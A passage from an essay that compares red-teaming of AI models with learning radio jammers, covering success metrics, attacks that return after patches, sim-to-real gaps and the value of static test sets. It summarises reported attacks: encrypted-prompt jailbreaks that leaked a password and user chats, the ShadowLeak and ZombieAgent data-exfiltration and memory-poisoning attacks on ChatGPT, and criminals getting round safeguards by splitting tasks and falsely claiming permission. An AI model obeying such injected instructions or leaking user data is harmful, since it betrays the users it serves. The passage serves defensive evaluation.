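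Limiting what an AI system can do, as plan-then-execute systems do, comes closer to the radio's guarantee. But a fixed plan protects only the actions it covers, and it doesn't prevent a harmful answer in the reply itself.

### What one success costs

A radio that loses 1 percent of its slots loses about 1 percent of its messages and can usually resend them. Some messages are urgent enough that a delay does lasting harm, but the success rate is still a reasonable summary of how well the link works.

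An attacker may need only one success against an AI agent. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack that got Microsoft's Copilot to send out a password and another that got xAI's Grok to send out users' chats. The leaked chats do more lasting damage, because the owner of a leaked password can change it. Testers should therefore report the chance of at least one success over a realistic number of attempts, and separate attacks that do lasting damage from those that only waste time.

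Attackers can also share what they find, and a jailbreak that works on one language model may work on another. A jammer that has learned one radio's habits, by contrast, has learned little about a radio with different habits. The method used against Grok had also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini, according to SC Media. CyberScoop's interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small models with downloadable weights and that worked directly on the most advanced systems. The number of queries to the real target may therefore greatly understate how much an attacker has practised.

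Unlike a radio, which can't ban a jammer, a company can close an attacker's account or limit the number of queries. With a limit of ten tries, an attack that works 1 percent of the time has only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker with 50 accounts gets 500 tries, which raises that chance to about 99 percent. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company can recognise the same attacker across accounts. Recognising the attacker is harder in prompt injection, where the queries come from the victims' own accounts.

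### How real attackers respond to patches

There is little public evidence about what criminals do after a company patches a model. The clearest example of an attack returning after a fix comes from security researchers. In September 2025, the security firm Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack that got a ChatGPT research agent to leak private data. OpenAI then blocked it. In January 2026, Radware (2026) announced a similar attack called ZombieAgent. *Ars Technica*'s report, reposted as *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, describes ZombieAgent as a revival of ShadowLeak that took only "modest effort".

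OpenAI's protection had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, the revised attack got data out through web addresses without changing them. The fix had blocked one route but left the underlying weakness in place. The new attack also planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so a single success could affect later conversations. Radware sells security products, so it has an interest in publicising such weaknesses, but the example is still good evidence that blocking a known attack may protect a defender for only a few months.

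Criminals may not need to work this hard. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied logs of prompts recovered from attackers' computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that the attackers got round safeguards by dividing a task across several sessions and claiming to own the systems they targeted. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, according to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*. Most of the time, the attackers just claimed to have permission. Convective, a consultancy that builds such safeguards, recommends checking permission outside the model, where a false claim would have no effect.

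These logs record what attackers do when simple methods work, so researchers can't tell from them what the same people would do if those methods stopped working. Attackers who leave their logs where researchers can recover them may also be less careful than others. The logs are a good reason to include simple requests in any test, but they don't establish that adaptive attacks are only a laboratory concern.

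The speed of patching also matters. A researcher at the security firm Adversa found the Grok attack, and xAI learned of it in June 2026, but it still worked when reporters covered it in August. For an attacker who can make many attempts a day, a defence that stays the same that long is effectively frozen. Tests against a frozen model are therefore more realistic than they may seem, at least for weaknesses that companies are slow to fix.

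### How far the radio results hold on hardware

Most of the evidence about learning jammers comes from simulation, so the comparison with AI systems also depends on whether the simulations accurately model real radios. In *Mitigating RF jamming attacks at the physical layer with machine learning*, Jacovic, Rey and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate defences in simulation or on hardware under very specific jamming conditions. Strict rules on radio emissions also make large outdoor tests difficult.

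Simulations leave out some difficulties of real equipment. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming perfect sensing, when real devices make measurement errors. It adds that mismatched delays can make a policy too slow to respond to rapidly changing jamming.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, defines the "sim-to-real gap" as the performance a policy loses when moved from the simulator to the physical network. Engineers can narrow it by calibrating the simulator with real measurements, training across many varied simulations, or adapting the policy to the real system. The ideal policy for a real network is generally unknown, so engineers compare the learned policy with the strongest alternative they have. A weak comparison makes the result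 look better than it is, as with exploitability.

Kafle, Jagannath and colleagues (2023) reported the most informative test of this kind in *Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Jammer-Resilient Frequency and Power Allocation*. They trained radios in five simulated networks, averaging the radios' neural networks during training so that each could learn from conditions the others had met. The share of successful transmissions approached 100 percent by the end of training. The researchers then loaded the trained policy onto real radios, which sent video over two available channels while a jammer changed frequency at random every ten seconds.

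In three layouts that differed from the training networks, the learned policy delivered 90 to 91 percent of packets. A radio that chose its channel and power at random delivered 45 to 49 percent, and one that always transmitted at full power on the channel with the least interference delivered 72 to 76 percent. So the policy lost perhaps ten percentage points outside the simulator, although the networks differed and the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

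The learned policy did even better in another set of tests, delivering about 98 percent of packets against a constant jammer, a randomly hopping one and one that swept its signal across each channel. For two of these jammers, the delivery rates of the comparison radios, random and least-interference, match those from the earlier layouts to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

None of these jammers learned. As in the two-channel game, a jammer that chose its frequency at random for every packet would limit any radio to delivering about 50 percent of its packets, provided the radio couldn't sense the choice in time and lost every jammed packet. The radio could deliver 90 percent because the jammer stayed on one frequency for ten seconds, which gave the radio plenty of time to switch to another.

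Other hardware tests have similar limits. In the testbed in *A Game-Theoretic Learning Framework for Multi-Agent Intelligent Wireless Networks* (2018), two pairs of radios sent pictures over five channels and avoided each other and a jammer that swept the channels in order. In *Spectrum-Agile Cognitive Interference Avoidance Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aref and Jayaweera (2019) first simulated six channels with three sources of interference and a jammer that followed fixed probabilities. Their radio's average signal quality was 3.12 out of 4, compared with 2.14 for random choice. They then ran the method on a real receiver in a laboratory, where only three of ten channels were free, and report that it adapted quickly to sudden changes.

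Slimeni, Chtourou and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Q-learning based channel selection for cognitive radio networks*, also found that the same method performed best in simulation and in measurements on real radios. Learned policies for avoiding a fixed or randomly moving jammer therefore seem to work on hardware, though not quite as well as in simulation.

There is much less hardware evidence about opponents that learn. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) used three small indoor radios less than a metre apart to check whether its countermeasures would escape detection by a trained classifier. In *Multi-agent Learning based Anti-jamming Communications Against Cognitive Jammers*, both sides learned over the air, but we can't tell from the relative improvements whether they cycled or how exploitable either was. The evidence for cycling and exploitability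 comes from mathematics, simulation, and experiments with games and language models.

Red-teamers have one advantage over radio engineers because they can attack the exact model a company intends to release. But they often test it in artificial surroundings. In the web-agent study, the websites were screenshots with a pop-up placed on top, and the passwords were fake. If a model behaves differently on a live site, then red-teaming would have a gap between simulation and reality too.

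### What static test sets are still good for

The test for cycling is partly a static test, because replaying old attacks after an update requires a stored set of them. In the invented table, a file of prompts from the January attacker would have been enough to reveal the problem with the August defence. Software developers use regression tests in the same way, to check that a change hasn't brought back an old fault.

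Static sets also make comparisons easier, because when every model faces the same prompts, a difference in the results can't come from one attacker having trained longer or had a luckier start. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test and chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. Their method can show whether a defence fails, but it isn't good for ranking defences. But a ranking on static attacks may change completely when the attacker adapts, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

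Fixed tests also require fewer runs. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran each of their 180 fixed pages three times, for 540 runs. An adaptive search could add up to ten runs per page, bringing the total to as many as 2,340 for each defence and agent. For most of the fixed tests, they recorded the undefended agent once, then checked when each detector would have raised an alarm, so they didn't need new runs. An adaptive attacker has to start again for every defence.

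The fixed set was also enough to reject 16 of the 21 combinations of defence and agent, so it makes sense to run it first and save the more intensive search for defences that pass.

A static set of attacks can also resemble what some real attackers do. The people in the Talos logs used simple methods, and a model that resists a list of known tricks will probably stop many of them. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that filters are useful because they can block unsophisticated attacks, even though a determined attacker gets past them.

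The choice of attacks still matters. Several defences in the web-agent study stopped almost every attack from an older static benchmark, where the malicious request appears openly in pop-ups, but most defences did nothing to stop the newer pages, which were also static but made the request look routine. Developers also need to record which attacks have entered the training data, because a low success rate for those attacks may show only that the model has learned to recognise them.
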